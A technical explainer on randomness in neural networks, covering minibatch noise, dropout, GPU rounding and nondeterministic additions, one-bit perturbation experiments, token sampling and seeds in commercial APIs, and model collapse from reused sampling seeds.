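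Minibatches also work without fresh randomness. With the same batches in the same order on every pass, accuracy was 95.25%. The small drop in accuracy came mostly from a layer type that rescales activations using the other images in the batch, and a different rescaling method reduced the gap to 0.11 points. Some kinds of random noise can't replace minibatches. Adding simple random noise to the full gradient lowered accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41%, and multiplying the gradient by random factors raised it only to 79.25%. Wu and colleagues found that artificial noise can work as well as minibatch noise if it has the same overall size and is strongest in the same directions, even if its distribution otherwise differs.

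Whether more noise helps also depends on how the network learns. In small image classifiers, Sclocchi and colleagues found that more noise could raise or lower the error, depending on the scale of the network's output at the start of training. In their explanation, noise enlarges weights in directions irrelevant to the task, so the useful weights must grow larger before the network fits all its training examples. Training therefore takes longer and changes the weights more. The temperature at which these effects begin falls as the training set grows. For networks whose weights barely move in training, it is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data roughly halves it.

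### One pass through the data

The image classifiers were trained on each picture hundreds of times. Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once, and small batches then seem to lose their advantage. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, trained image classifiers and GPT-2-small both ways. When the models passed repeatedly through a limited dataset, small batches eventually gave a lower loss on new data. When the training data was always fresh, larger batches gave a lower loss after the same number of steps, and the remaining benefit of small batches was that each step took less compute.

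Vyas and colleagues tested whether large batches lead models to a better solution that small batches never reach. They trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences for 60% of the run and then switched to 512. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a model trained with batches of 512 throughout, shifted in time. They also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to each next token. After the switch, the model differed from a low-noise model about as much as two low-noise models with different seeds differed from each other. The extra noise therefore had no measurable effect on the learned function once training continued without it, although the usual differences between seeds remained.

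The amount of noise still affects how best to train. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) compared optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, and found that the best one for language model pretraining depends on the batch size even after extensive tuning. Increasing the batch size 16-fold partway through training opened a gap in loss. Keeping the small-batch updates in the 0.001% of directions where the loss curves most steeply closed up to 59.5% of that gap over the next 8% of training, while keeping them in an equal number of random directions barely helped.

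Results from single-pass training also apply to less of current practice than they once did. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports that training for several passes, particularly on the best data, has become common as high-quality text runs short.

### The loss barrier

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, devised a test for when data order stops deciding where a network ends up. They trained a network for k steps, copied it, and finished training the two copies with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. This gave two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂. They then measured the error of networks with the mixed weights

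αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

for 30 values of α between 0 and 1, which trace a straight line from one copy to the other. The loss barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error of the two copies. If it was below two percentage points, they counted the network as stable, meaning that both copies had ended in one connected region of low error.

A barrier between two copies doesn't prove that data order changed the function or the code. The two-unit network that computes |x| can have first-layer weights (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and both versions are exactly right. Halfway between them, both weights are zero and the network outputs zero for every input. The barrier is therefore high, even though the two networks compute the same function and differ only in the order of their units. A flat line is more informative, because it suggests that the corresponding units of the two copies have much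 the same roles, and that these roles were largely settled when the experimenters made the copy.

A small network for handwritten digits was stable from the start. When the larger image classifiers were copied at step 0, error on the line between the trained copies rose to the level of random guessing. ResNet-20 became stable after 2,000 of its 63,000 steps, about 3% of training, and VGG-16 after 1.5%. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, Inception-v3 took 16% of training and ResNet-50 took 20%. Copies made later have less time to separate, which might have produced this pattern on its own, so Frankle and colleagues also trained copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps after the split. The rise in error was indistinguishable from the rise when copies were trained only for the remaining steps.

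In these classifiers, then, data order early in training helps determine which region the network reaches, and later order only determines where in that region it stops. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the experiment with newer combinations of networks and datasets and again found that later splits produced smaller barriers. For late splits, the curvature of the loss varied more along the line than the loss itself, so the copies were still distinguishable. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that a straight low-loss path typically requires either shared early training or reordering the units.

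Language models don't always settle this early. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, cite earlier work in which training noise alone sent fine-tuned copies of a language model to different regions. In their own experiments, they made controlled changes to as little as one weight and found that more pretraining sometimes made a language model less stable. Copies in the same region can also give different answers, because the test for a shared region measures only average error.

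### How dropout works

Dropout adds randomness inside the network. At each training step, it draws a random mask that sets each activation in a layer to zero with probability p. It then divides the remaining activations by 1 − p, which keeps every unit's average activation the same.

Suppose four units have activations 2, 4, 1 and 3, and p is 0.5. If the mask keeps the first and third units, the layer passes on 4, 0, 2 and 0. A unit in the next layer that adds these numbers gets 6. With the opposite mask, it gets 0 + 8 + 0 + 6 = 14. The average sum over all 16 equally likely masks is 10, the same as without dropout. After training, the program stops drawing masks and rescaling, so the layer always passes on 2, 4, 1 and 3.

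The average over masks matches the ordinary network exactly only if the next operation is linear. If the next unit computes max(0, sum − 10), its output is 0 without dropout but positive for every mask that gives a sum above 10. The finished network therefore only approximates the average of the masked ones.

Dropout makes it risky to depend on one unit. Suppose the next layer should receive 8 on average. If a single unit supplies this value, with p = 0.5 the layer receives either 0 or 16, a variance of 64. If four units supply 2 each, the average is still 8 but the variance is 16. With k equal contributions, the variance falls as 1/k. Under a squared-error loss, the expected loss is the squared error of the average plus this variance, so training favours spreading the information over several units, which uses up units that could have represented something else.

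### Dropout in language models

Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012, with a dropout probability of 0.5, to stop networks from fitting accidental details of their training examples (overfitting). Later language models such as GPT-2 used 0.1, and the developers of more recent open models such as LLaMA don't report using it.

 

In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether dropout helps when a language model is pretrained with a single pass through the data. They pretrained BERT, which fills in masked words, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, using dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Models without dropout had the lowest loss. Without dropout, the Pythia models were also better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and the BERT models were better at answering questions after fine-tuning.

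They hypothesized that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact. To test this, they tried to change facts in the BERT models, reasoning that a fact stored in one place should be easier to overwrite. Edits made with MEND, which uses gradients to edit weights, succeeded more often in models trained without dropout, but edits made with ReFT, which intervenes on activations, showed no significant difference. The MEND result supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because they did not count the copies, and a model trained without dropout might be easier to edit for other reasons.

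Dropout remains useful when models see the same text repeatedly. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), rates of 0.1 and 0.3 in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, clearly improved loss and task scores in multi-pass training, while 0.5 was too high. Dropout in the attention layers stopped the loss on held-out text from rising but did not significantly improve task scores. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) similarly used attention dropout of 0.1 for small models trained for ten passes and none for larger models, whose English versions were trained for one pass. Randomness in the data can also counter overfitting, as in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which gives the model many random variations of the same text.

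### Dropout left on

Some engineers keep dropout on after training, so the network's encoding of an input varies randomly between runs. They run the same input many times and treat the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani proposed this method, called Monte Carlo dropout, in 2016.

In the four-unit example, the sum has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5. Averaging 30 passes reduces the standard deviation to 1. A single pass is a poor estimate of the encoding, since each unit's activation is either zero or twice its usual value. For a wide layer with dropout only at that layer, the cosine similarity between two passes of the same input is about 1 − p, so it is about 0.5 when p = 0.5 and 0.9 when p = 0.1.

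Monte Carlo dropout makes individual activations noisy, but it doesn't make the underlying representation more arbitrary. The probabilities of the different activations depend only on the weights, the input and p, and reusing a seed reproduces any particular sequence of masks. If two different inputs get independent masks, the expected inner product of their activations is exactly what it would be without dropout, because each activation keeps its average. Averaging over many passes therefore recovers the ordinary similarities between different inputs at that layer. Later layers are nonlinear, so their similarities can still differ from the values without dropout.

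The spread is harder to interpret, because the measured uncertainty depends partly on the dropout rate the engineer chose. With the same four activations and p = 0.1, the standard deviation of the sum is about 1.8 instead of 5.5, although the network's weights are unchanged. In a language model trained without dropout, random masks also create conditions that were absent from training, so the spread may reflect the model's fragility more than its uncertainty about the answer.

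### What stays in the weights

When training stops, the weights keep the displacement caused by the last minibatch errors. Some of this displacement can be removed. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) found that task scores fluctuate between checkpoints even late in training, and that averaging the weights of several checkpoints reduces the fluctuation. Switching to larger batches before the end, as Vyas and colleagues did, also removes excess noise. If a run entered one of two regions separated by a barrier early in training, neither method is likely to move it to the other, since its late checkpoints normally all lie in the region it has already reached.

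The order of training data can also leave a detectable record in a model's activations. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a language model with about a billion weights on six sets of facts about 16,000 people under invented names, one set after another. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, could tell names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names it had not been trained on. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the facts were mixed from the start, the probe did no better than chance, so the record comes from training in separate stages, and ordinary shuffling may leave no such trace.

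Dropout masks are removed after training, but the model keeps the weights it learned under them. Liu, Bauer and Manning trained models that used dropout only for the first 35% of training, and these models still performed worse at the end than models that had never used it.

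## Rounding errors in training and how training amplifies them

Data order and dropout come from random number generators, so a seed can reproduce them. Two training runs with every seed fixed can still end at different weights, because the hardware may add the same numbers in a different order.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation. Each number has a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent that gives its size. Single precision, a common 32-bit format, has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. The gap between neighbouring numbers therefore grows with their size, from about 0.0000001 near 1 to 8 near 100 million. The machine rounds the result of every addition to a number it can store.

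This sum, adapted from Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, uses the same three numbers twice:

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ = 0 + 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶

10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) = 10⁸ − 10⁸ = 0

In the second line, 10⁻⁶ is far smaller than the gap of 8, so it is lost in rounding. The result depends only on how the additions are grouped, because swapping the two numbers in a single addition never changes it. The effect is usually much smaller than in this example. In one test by Summers and Dinneen, it changed an operation's output by 0.003%.

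The sums in a network can have thousands of terms, and a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores that can work on parts of a sum at the same time. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps, but adding them in pairs takes only three, with four additions at once, then two, then one. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes each way of grouping the additions as a tree and shows that the tree mainly determines the last bits of the result. The tree depends on details such as how many threads share the work, which programmers and automatic tuning tools choose for speed. Two programs that compute the same sum can therefore give different results, even if each program gives the same result every time it runs.

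### Atomic additions

Some GPU programs don't fully fix the order in which they add numbers. For example, several cores may each compute part of a sum and then add it to a total in one memory location. An atomic addition lets each core update the total without interference from the others, so no contribution is lost, but it doesn't control which core goes first. The cores add their parts as they finish, in an order that depends on the GPU's scheduler. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that the scheduler's behavior is not reproducible across runs.

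Atomic additions matter most in the backward pass, the part of training that works back through the layers to compute the gradients. Attention is the clearest case. It compares each token's "query" with the "keys" of other tokens and uses the results to average their "values". In the forward pass, a single group of threads typically computes the whole output for a query, in a fixed order. In the backward pass, the gradient for a key sums contributions from all queries, and the gradient for a query sums contributions from all keys. FlashAttention, a widely used attention program, divides this work by keys. Each core can finish the sums for its own keys, but many cores contribute to each query's gradient, and they combine their contributions with atomic additions.

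Qiang and colleagues ran the same backward pass ten times on identical inputs. The largest difference in any gradient value averaged 0.00024, or 0.00049 when tokens could attend only to earlier tokens, as in most language models. The difference was zero when the additions ran in a fixed order. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its language models, identifies a similar problem in mixture-of-experts layers, where several GPUs write to the same buffer at once.

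No seed controls the order of atomic additions, so engineers have to impose a fixed order, which makes some cores wait. In FlashAttention-3, imposing an order reduces the throughput of attention's backward pass by up to 37.9%. Qiang and colleagues rescheduled the work to reduce waiting, which made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast and sped up whole transformer blocks by about 5% on average. DeepSeek's engineers gave each core its own buffer, then added up the buffers' contents in a fixed order. They report minimal overhead for their deterministic programs and use them to trace the causes of sudden jumps in the loss.

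Most other operations in large training runs can be made deterministic with little overhead. But according to Yang and colleagues, the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a widely used software library, guarantees the same results only within one release on one platform, and it stops with an error if an operation has no deterministic version.

### Varying one source at a time

Rounding differences are tiny compared with the difference between two random sets of starting weights, but Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, found that they matter a great deal. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, 50 times with the same seeds and 50 times with different ones. With the same seeds, only GPU rounding varied, yet the standard deviation was 74% as large as with different seeds for accuracy and 87% as large for loss. They concluded that rounding accounts for most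 of the variation. That conclusion assumes that each source contributes a share of the total, which need not be true.

Summers and Dinneen tested the sources separately. They trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 500 passes through the data, 100 times for each source. The sources were the starting weights, the data order, the random crops and flips of the training images, and the rounding in cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural network operations. They also trained 100 networks with everything varying, and 100 that differed only in one bit of one starting weight. Disagreement is the average share of test images on which two networks gave different answers. The last column gives the accuracy gained by averaging two networks' predictions, which would be zero if the networks were identical.

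| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement | Gain from averaging two networks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% | 1.81 |
| Crops and flips | 0.23 | 10.7% | 1.83 |
| cuDNN rounding | 0.22 | 10.5% | 1.76 |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% | 1.82 |

Varying all four sources together gave a standard deviation of 0.26 points, and varying any one of them alone produces nearly as much variation. If the sources made separate contributions, their variances would add up, and the combined standard deviation would be about 0.47 points. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of the variation comes from rounding.

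Summers and Dinneen also compared the networks' internal activations layer by layer, using a standard similarity measure, and found that the source of the variation made little difference to how similar two networks were. Results were similar for a small language model, where two copies disagreed on 17.3% of predictions when only the starting weights varied and on 17.7% when only one bit varied.

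Other studies disagree about which source matters most. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, lists one study in which fixing the starting weights made networks agree more but fixing the data order did not, and another in which data order had the larger effect. Training length may explain some of the conflict, because the sources have distinguishable effects early in training but not after longer training. When Jordan trained a small ResNet for 4 passes, varying just the starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.38 points, against 0.45 when the starting weights, data order and image alterations all varied. After 64 passes the figures were 0.158 and 0.160, with no detectable difference over 4,000 runs.

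### The one-bit experiment

For the last row of the table, Summers and Dinneen made the smallest change that single precision allows. They moved one randomly chosen weight in the first layer to the next storable number, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. They kept everything else the same, including the order of every addition.

In one pair of runs, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 points after one pass through the data, 2.33 points after two and 10.42 points after three (41.27% against 30.85%). The accuracies later converged to 90.12% and 90.0%. Across the 100 one-bit runs, however, pairs of finished networks disagreed about as often as pairs with entirely different starting weights.

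This explains why the rows of the table are so similar. Data order, image alterations and rounding all change some weight by at least one bit, so each causes at least as much variation as the one-bit change. Replacing all the starting weights causes hardly any more. In these networks, how much the results differ depends on the instability of training and hardly at all on the size of the original disturbance.

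Jordan replicated the result by multiplying one randomly chosen weight by 1.001. After 128 training passes, the changed and unchanged networks gave different predictions for 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained from different seeds. After short training, the two rates were further apart, at 7.0–7.5% for the changed and unchanged networks and about 8.5% for different seeds.

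The result also held for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where changing one bit produced 20.6% disagreement and all sources of randomness together produced 20.7%. It was weaker for some simple networks. The corresponding figures were 0.30% and 0.56% on handwritten digits, and 6.4% and 12.7% for a network with a single convolutional hidden layer on CIFAR-10.

### How training makes a small difference grow

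A linear model, which has no hidden layer, doesn't amplify the change. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in such a model, none of its test predictions changed. Adding one fully connected hidden layer raised the disagreement in test predictions to 23.4%.

The reason lies in the shape of the loss. Take two copies of a network with a single weight, which differ by a small amount δ. In each training step, both copies subtract the learning rate η times the gradient. If h is the curvature of the loss (how fast the gradient changes as the weight changes), the difference after one step is about

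δ × (1 − ηh).

A linear model with a standard loss has no negative curvature, so as long as the learning rate is not too high, the factor 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1 and the difference can't grow. With hidden layers, the curvature can be negative in some directions, and the difference can grow along them. If η = 0.1 and h = −0.5, the factor is 1.05, and a difference of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ reaches 0.01 after about 345 steps. The CIFAR-10 networks took about 98 steps per pass, so this would take fewer than four of their 500 passes.

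Kwok and colleagues derive the same relation for networks with many weights. It predicts that the distance between copies grows exponentially if the curvature stays the same, but in their experiments the distance did not grow exponentially over training. The formula therefore shows how a small difference can grow, but poorly predicts how fast it grows in practice.

Thresholds inside the network can also turn a small difference into a large one. Suppose the first unit in the two-unit network for |x| already fits positive inputs. If the second unit's weight starts at −0.0000001, training makes it more negative and the network learns |x|. If it starts at 0.0000001, neither unit responds to negative inputs, so those inputs produce no gradient. Positive inputs barely move the weight because the first unit already fits them, so the network gets stuck at max(0, x).

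### The butterfly effect

The one-bit experiment changes a weight before training begins. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok and colleagues tested how the timing of the change affects the result. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, changed the weights of one copy once, and trained both copies with the same batches, the same image alterations and deterministic arithmetic. Without the change, the two copies stayed identical, so any difference at the end came from the change. They mainly measured the loss barrier between the two sets of final weights.

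For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training produced a barrier, even though the change was well below the level of hardware rounding noise. Small changes made 0.5% of the way through training produced much lower barriers. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the starting weights, produced any barrier.

A barrier can arise just because two networks have the same units in a different order, so Kwok and colleagues also reordered one copy's units to match the other's as closely as possible. This did not lower the barriers. A better matching method might, but copies with higher barriers also had less similar activations in the last block of layers, by a measure that ignores unit order. The small change therefore seems to alter the representation itself, not only the order of its units.

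Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start and using a wider, shallower network each made training more stable, but even combining them did not eliminate the barriers.

Pretrained networks were far more stable in most of the image experiments. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Changes made at the start of fine-tuning, of up to 1% of the size of the starting weights, left no measurable barrier. Language models were less predictable. On two of five tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining (2 million steps) had higher barriers than those at 20,000 and 200,000 steps.

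### Noise that begins late

These results seem to conflict with another experiment by Summers and Dinneen, who trained 100 networks identically for a number of passes and only then let one source of randomness vary. The spread in accuracy was nearly as large when the variation began after 50 of the 500 passes as when it began at the start, and it declined only gradually for later starts. If only the start of training were sensitive, delaying the variation should have removed most of the spread.

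One difference is that their noise continued from when it began until the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change. When Kwok and colleagues compared the two, the single change gave lower barriers than continuing noise. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap in a small language model between using new batches at every step and making a one-time change.

The experiments also measure different things, and two networks with no barrier between them can still have weights that are far apart and give different answers. In the fine-tuned ResNet-50s, the size of the initial change made almost no difference to the final distance between the two copies' weights. The distance was 39.4 when the change was 0.001% of the size of the starting weights and 39.5 when it was 0.1%, with no measurable barrier in either case. Kwok and colleagues note that networks without a barrier between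 them still have different activations.

The two findings are compatible because early steps largely determine which region an image classifier reaches, but training remains unstable within that region, so late noise can still change individual answers. Jordan made a single change at different points in training and measured disagreement in answers instead of barriers. Later changes caused less disagreement.

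### Whether the resulting networks differ in quality

If a rounding difference can change a network's answer on one image in ten, some training runs might produce better networks than others. Jordan tested this by training a 9-layer ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. After 64 passes through the data, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best run was 1.4 points more accurate than the worst.

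Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half. If some networks were really better, those that did well on the first half should also have done well on the second. But the top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

The explanation is that the networks' errors are nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were unrelated, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. If errors on all n images are independent, the variance of the test error is

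(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

Images that every network gets right, or every network gets wrong, add nothing to this sum, so the variation comes from borderline images. About 840 images that each network had a 50% chance of classifying correctly would give a standard deviation of 14.5 images, or 0.145 percentage points. The formula gives the same value for the real test set, close to the observed 0.149.

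On a much larger test set, these independent errors would average out, leaving only the variation in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. Jordan proves that the observed variance minus the variance expected from independent errors estimates the variance in true accuracy, apart from a tiny correction. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy is 0.033 points, so about 95% of the observed variance comes from the particular choice of test images. For 1,000 ImageNet networks, the standard deviation was 0.118 points on the test set and an estimated 0.034 points in true accuracy. Training many times and keeping the network with the best test score would therefore barely improve accuracy on new images.

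For tasks with two classes, Jordan also derives a formula that predicts the variance on a test set from a single error rate:

variance ≈ error rate / (2n).

With 10,000 test examples and an error rate of 5%, the standard deviation would be about 0.16 points. The formula assumes that true accuracy hardly varies and that the runs are collectively well calibrated, meaning that if 30% of networks label certain images as cats, about 30% of those images really are cats. The formula closely fitted the results on 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10.

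Two of the networks can have equal accuracy and still disagree on about 5% of images. A rounding error may therefore change the answer that someone depends on in a borderline case.

Some training runs differ in quality. After only 4 passes through the training data, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.52 points. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-large 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases, the standard deviation was 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base. For BERT-large, training several times and keeping the best model can bring a real improvement.

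Networks can also differ in accuracy on data unlike their training data. For networks that were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.257 percentage points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same kinds of objects. The best and worst of 50 such networks would typically differ by more than one point on the drawings.

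## Random choice of output tokens

Starting weights, data order, dropout and rounding during training affect a finished network through its weights. Once those weights are fixed, the only deliberate source of randomness left in an ordinary language model is the draw that picks each output token.

### From scores to a token

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score z, often called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

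pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a positive number that whoever runs the model can choose. In an example adapted from Hydari and Iqbal, a customer-support agent has just read a refund request and has to pick a tool. Suppose the vocabulary contains only these three tool names, each a single token.

| Next token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 100% |
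| Escalate to a person | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Ask the customer a question | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0% |

At a temperature of 1, a token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. At 0.5, it is 7.4 times as likely, so the leading token's probability rises. A temperature of 0 would make the formula divide by zero, so programs switch to greedy decoding, which takes the highest-scoring token without random sampling. If two tokens tie, the program usually takes the one that comes first in the vocabulary.

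To sample, a program can lay the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and draw a random number u in that range. At T = 1, the agent looks up the order if u is below 0.665, escalates if u is between 0.665 and 0.910, and asks a question otherwise. If u = 0.8, it escalates. At T = 0.5, the first interval extends to 0.867, so the same draw makes the agent look up the order.

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable ones. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, top-p sampling keeps the first two tokens, and their probabilities become 73.1% and 26.9%.

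### Random text and fixed encodings

The program draws u after the network has computed all its activations for the current position, so the draw can't change them. The chosen token can't change them afterwards either, because each position in these models uses only the tokens up to and including its own. Replacing u = 0.8 with u = 0.3 changes the chosen token but none of the existing activations.

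But the chosen token becomes part of the input for every later position. After the agent's first draw, the activations at the next position can take three different values, one for each tool, with probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Anyone who knows the prompt and the chosen token can compute the activations exactly, apart from rounding. The distribution of activations given the whole text is therefore concentrated at a single value, while the distribution given only the prompt is a mixture with one value for each possible continuation. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of 20 tokens for a vocabulary of 50,000.

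Sampling makes the generated text random, but the network still encodes any given text the same way each time. Drawing a different token affects the activations just as a user typing a different word would. One way to check that the encoding is fixed is to save the generated text and run it through the network again. This reproduces the original activations after ordinary sampling, but not if dropout is left on.

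Models that write out their reasoning before answering also sample that text. Hydari and Iqbal point out that different reasoning on different occasions is not evidence that the network explores random paths internally. Outsiders can't always rerun the text to check this. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Haiku 5.5 omits its reasoning text from responses by default, and users can request only a summary.

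### One token in an agent

A different token may only change the wording in a chat, but it can matter much more in an agent, where a program executes the generated text as an instruction and adds the result to the model's input.

Suppose two runs of the support agent begin with the same request and generate the same text up to the name of the tool. In the first run, u is 0.3. The agent looks up the order in the database, reads in its history that the parcel never arrived, and issues a refund. In the second run, u is 0.8. The agent escalates the case without seeing the order's history, and a member of staff decides what to do. The two runs started from the same activations, but their inputs now differ by a database record as well as one token. Small differences inside a tool call can also matter. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query for "active" customers that in another run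 also includes "pending" ones.

These chances multiply over a long task. If an agent takes its usual option 90% of the time at each of 20 independent decisions, it will take that option every time in only about 12% of runs. Some differences have no consequences, since two runs can word a plan differently and still call the same tools and get the same results.

### What a sampling seed replays

Reusing a sampling seed reproduces the values of u, so two runs give the same text if the weights, input, decoding settings and arithmetic also match. If any of these changes, the same draws can select different tokens, as u = 0.8 did at two temperatures. For example, if rounding moves the boundary between the first two tools from 0.665 to 0.664, any draw between those values selects a different tool. At temperature 0 there are no draws, but rounding can still change the result when the top two tokens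 are nearly tied. After the texts diverge, the seed still produces the same draws, but the program applies them to different probabilities. Longer outputs have more chances to diverge, and Microsoft warns users of OpenAI's models on its Azure service that raising the length limit generally makes responses less repeatable, even with a seed.

A seed also doesn't fix anything outside the model. A web page or database can change between runs, and a slow tool can time out in one run but not in another. To repeat an agent's run, an experimenter has to record the tool results and feed them back in.

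### Temperature and seeds in commercial services

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can set the temperature and the seed, but customers of the big commercial services have been losing these controls.

In early 2025, Anthropic let users set Claude's temperature anywhere from 0 to 1, but noted that even 0 would not make the results fully deterministic. By mid-2026, any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k caused an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Non-default values can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. *Create a Message*, the reference page for Anthropic's main interface, lists neither a temperature nor a seed among the parameters. Some older models apparently still accept a temperature, because Anthropic noted in November 2026 that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might lack its watermark if the user changes the default temperature.

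According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers have to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so their users can't set a temperature.

OpenAI (2023) introduced a seed setting and expected outputs to "mostly be identical" if the seed, the other settings and a code identifying the server configuration all matched. *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for its older interface, still lists the seed but marks it as deprecated and does not guarantee determinism. The newer Responses interface has no seed setting, as a user points out in the OpenAI forum post *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*

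The evidence for Google's models is second-hand. According to the documentation for LangChain, a software library that connects applications to these models, users can set a seed, which works on a best-effort basis. If they don't set one, each request gets a random seed.

Users of GPT-6 Astra or the recent Claude models therefore can't turn sampling off or reliably replay it. They have to treat each answer as one draw from a distribution, and evaluators usually average over several draws.

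### Training on sampled text

In ordinary use, a sampled token affects only the rest of one conversation. If developers train a model on text it generated, the sampled tokens also affect its weights.

Earlier research found that models lose variety when trained repeatedly on their own output. The theoretical explanation is that small errors build up over generations, partly because each generation learns from a limited sample. This explanation assumes fresh random draws each time. Liu and Han (2026) showed in *Break Step* that a common way of using seeds breaks this assumption and can ruin a model's output within three generations.

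The problem starts in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. vLLM doesn't use the interval method. It draws a random number q for every token in the vocabulary, from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and picks the token with the largest p/q, where p is the token's probability. Each token is still picked with probability p. In the refund example at T = 1, suppose the three draws are 1.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The ratios are then 0.44, 1.22 and 0.10, so the agent escalates.

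When a user sends vLLM a batch of prompts with one seed, every request gets the same draws at the same step. Suppose a second customer's message gives the three tools probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%. With the same draws the ratios are 0.33, 1.00 and 0.33, and the agent escalates again, though escalation was now the least likely option. Averaged over the other tokens' draws, a token with probability p and draw x wins with probability

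exp(−x(1 − p)/p).

A token with a probability of 10% and a lucky draw of 0.05 therefore wins in about 64% of the requests that give it that probability. Each answer is still a valid sample on its own, so nobody could detect the problem by examining requests one at a time.

Training on these answers makes the lucky token more probable. If the next generation uses the same seed, the same draw favors that token again, and it is chosen even more often. Liu and Han describe this with a simple model in which training closes a fixed fraction of the gap between a token's probability and its share of the samples. If that fraction is one half, the 10% token rises to 37%, 64% and 81% over three generations. With a new draw each time, the expected change is zero. The model explains why reusing draws is dangerous, but it poorly predicts which language models will be affected most. In an experiment with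 thirteen language models, those predicted to be affected more tended to be affected less.

For the main experiments, Liu and Han used eight small models with 1 to 4 billion weights. In each generation, the model continued 4,200 Wikipedia paragraph openings, a filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them, so only text passed between generations. They measured variety as the fraction of four-word sequences that were unique. In the two models they tested under all four seed rules, this fraction began at 0.98 or higher.

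| Seed rule | Same draws across requests? | Same draws in every generation? | StableLM-2-1.6B after three generations | StableLM-3B after three generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed, reused | Yes | Yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| One seed, changed each generation | Yes | No | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| One seed per request, reused | No | Yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| One seed per request, changed each generation | No | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |

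Variety collapsed only when all requests shared the same random draws and every generation repeated them. In that case, seven of the eight models lost variety quickly, ending between 0.045 and 0.38, while the same seven stayed at 0.98 or above with independent seeds. Reusing a seed across generations does no harm if each request has its own.

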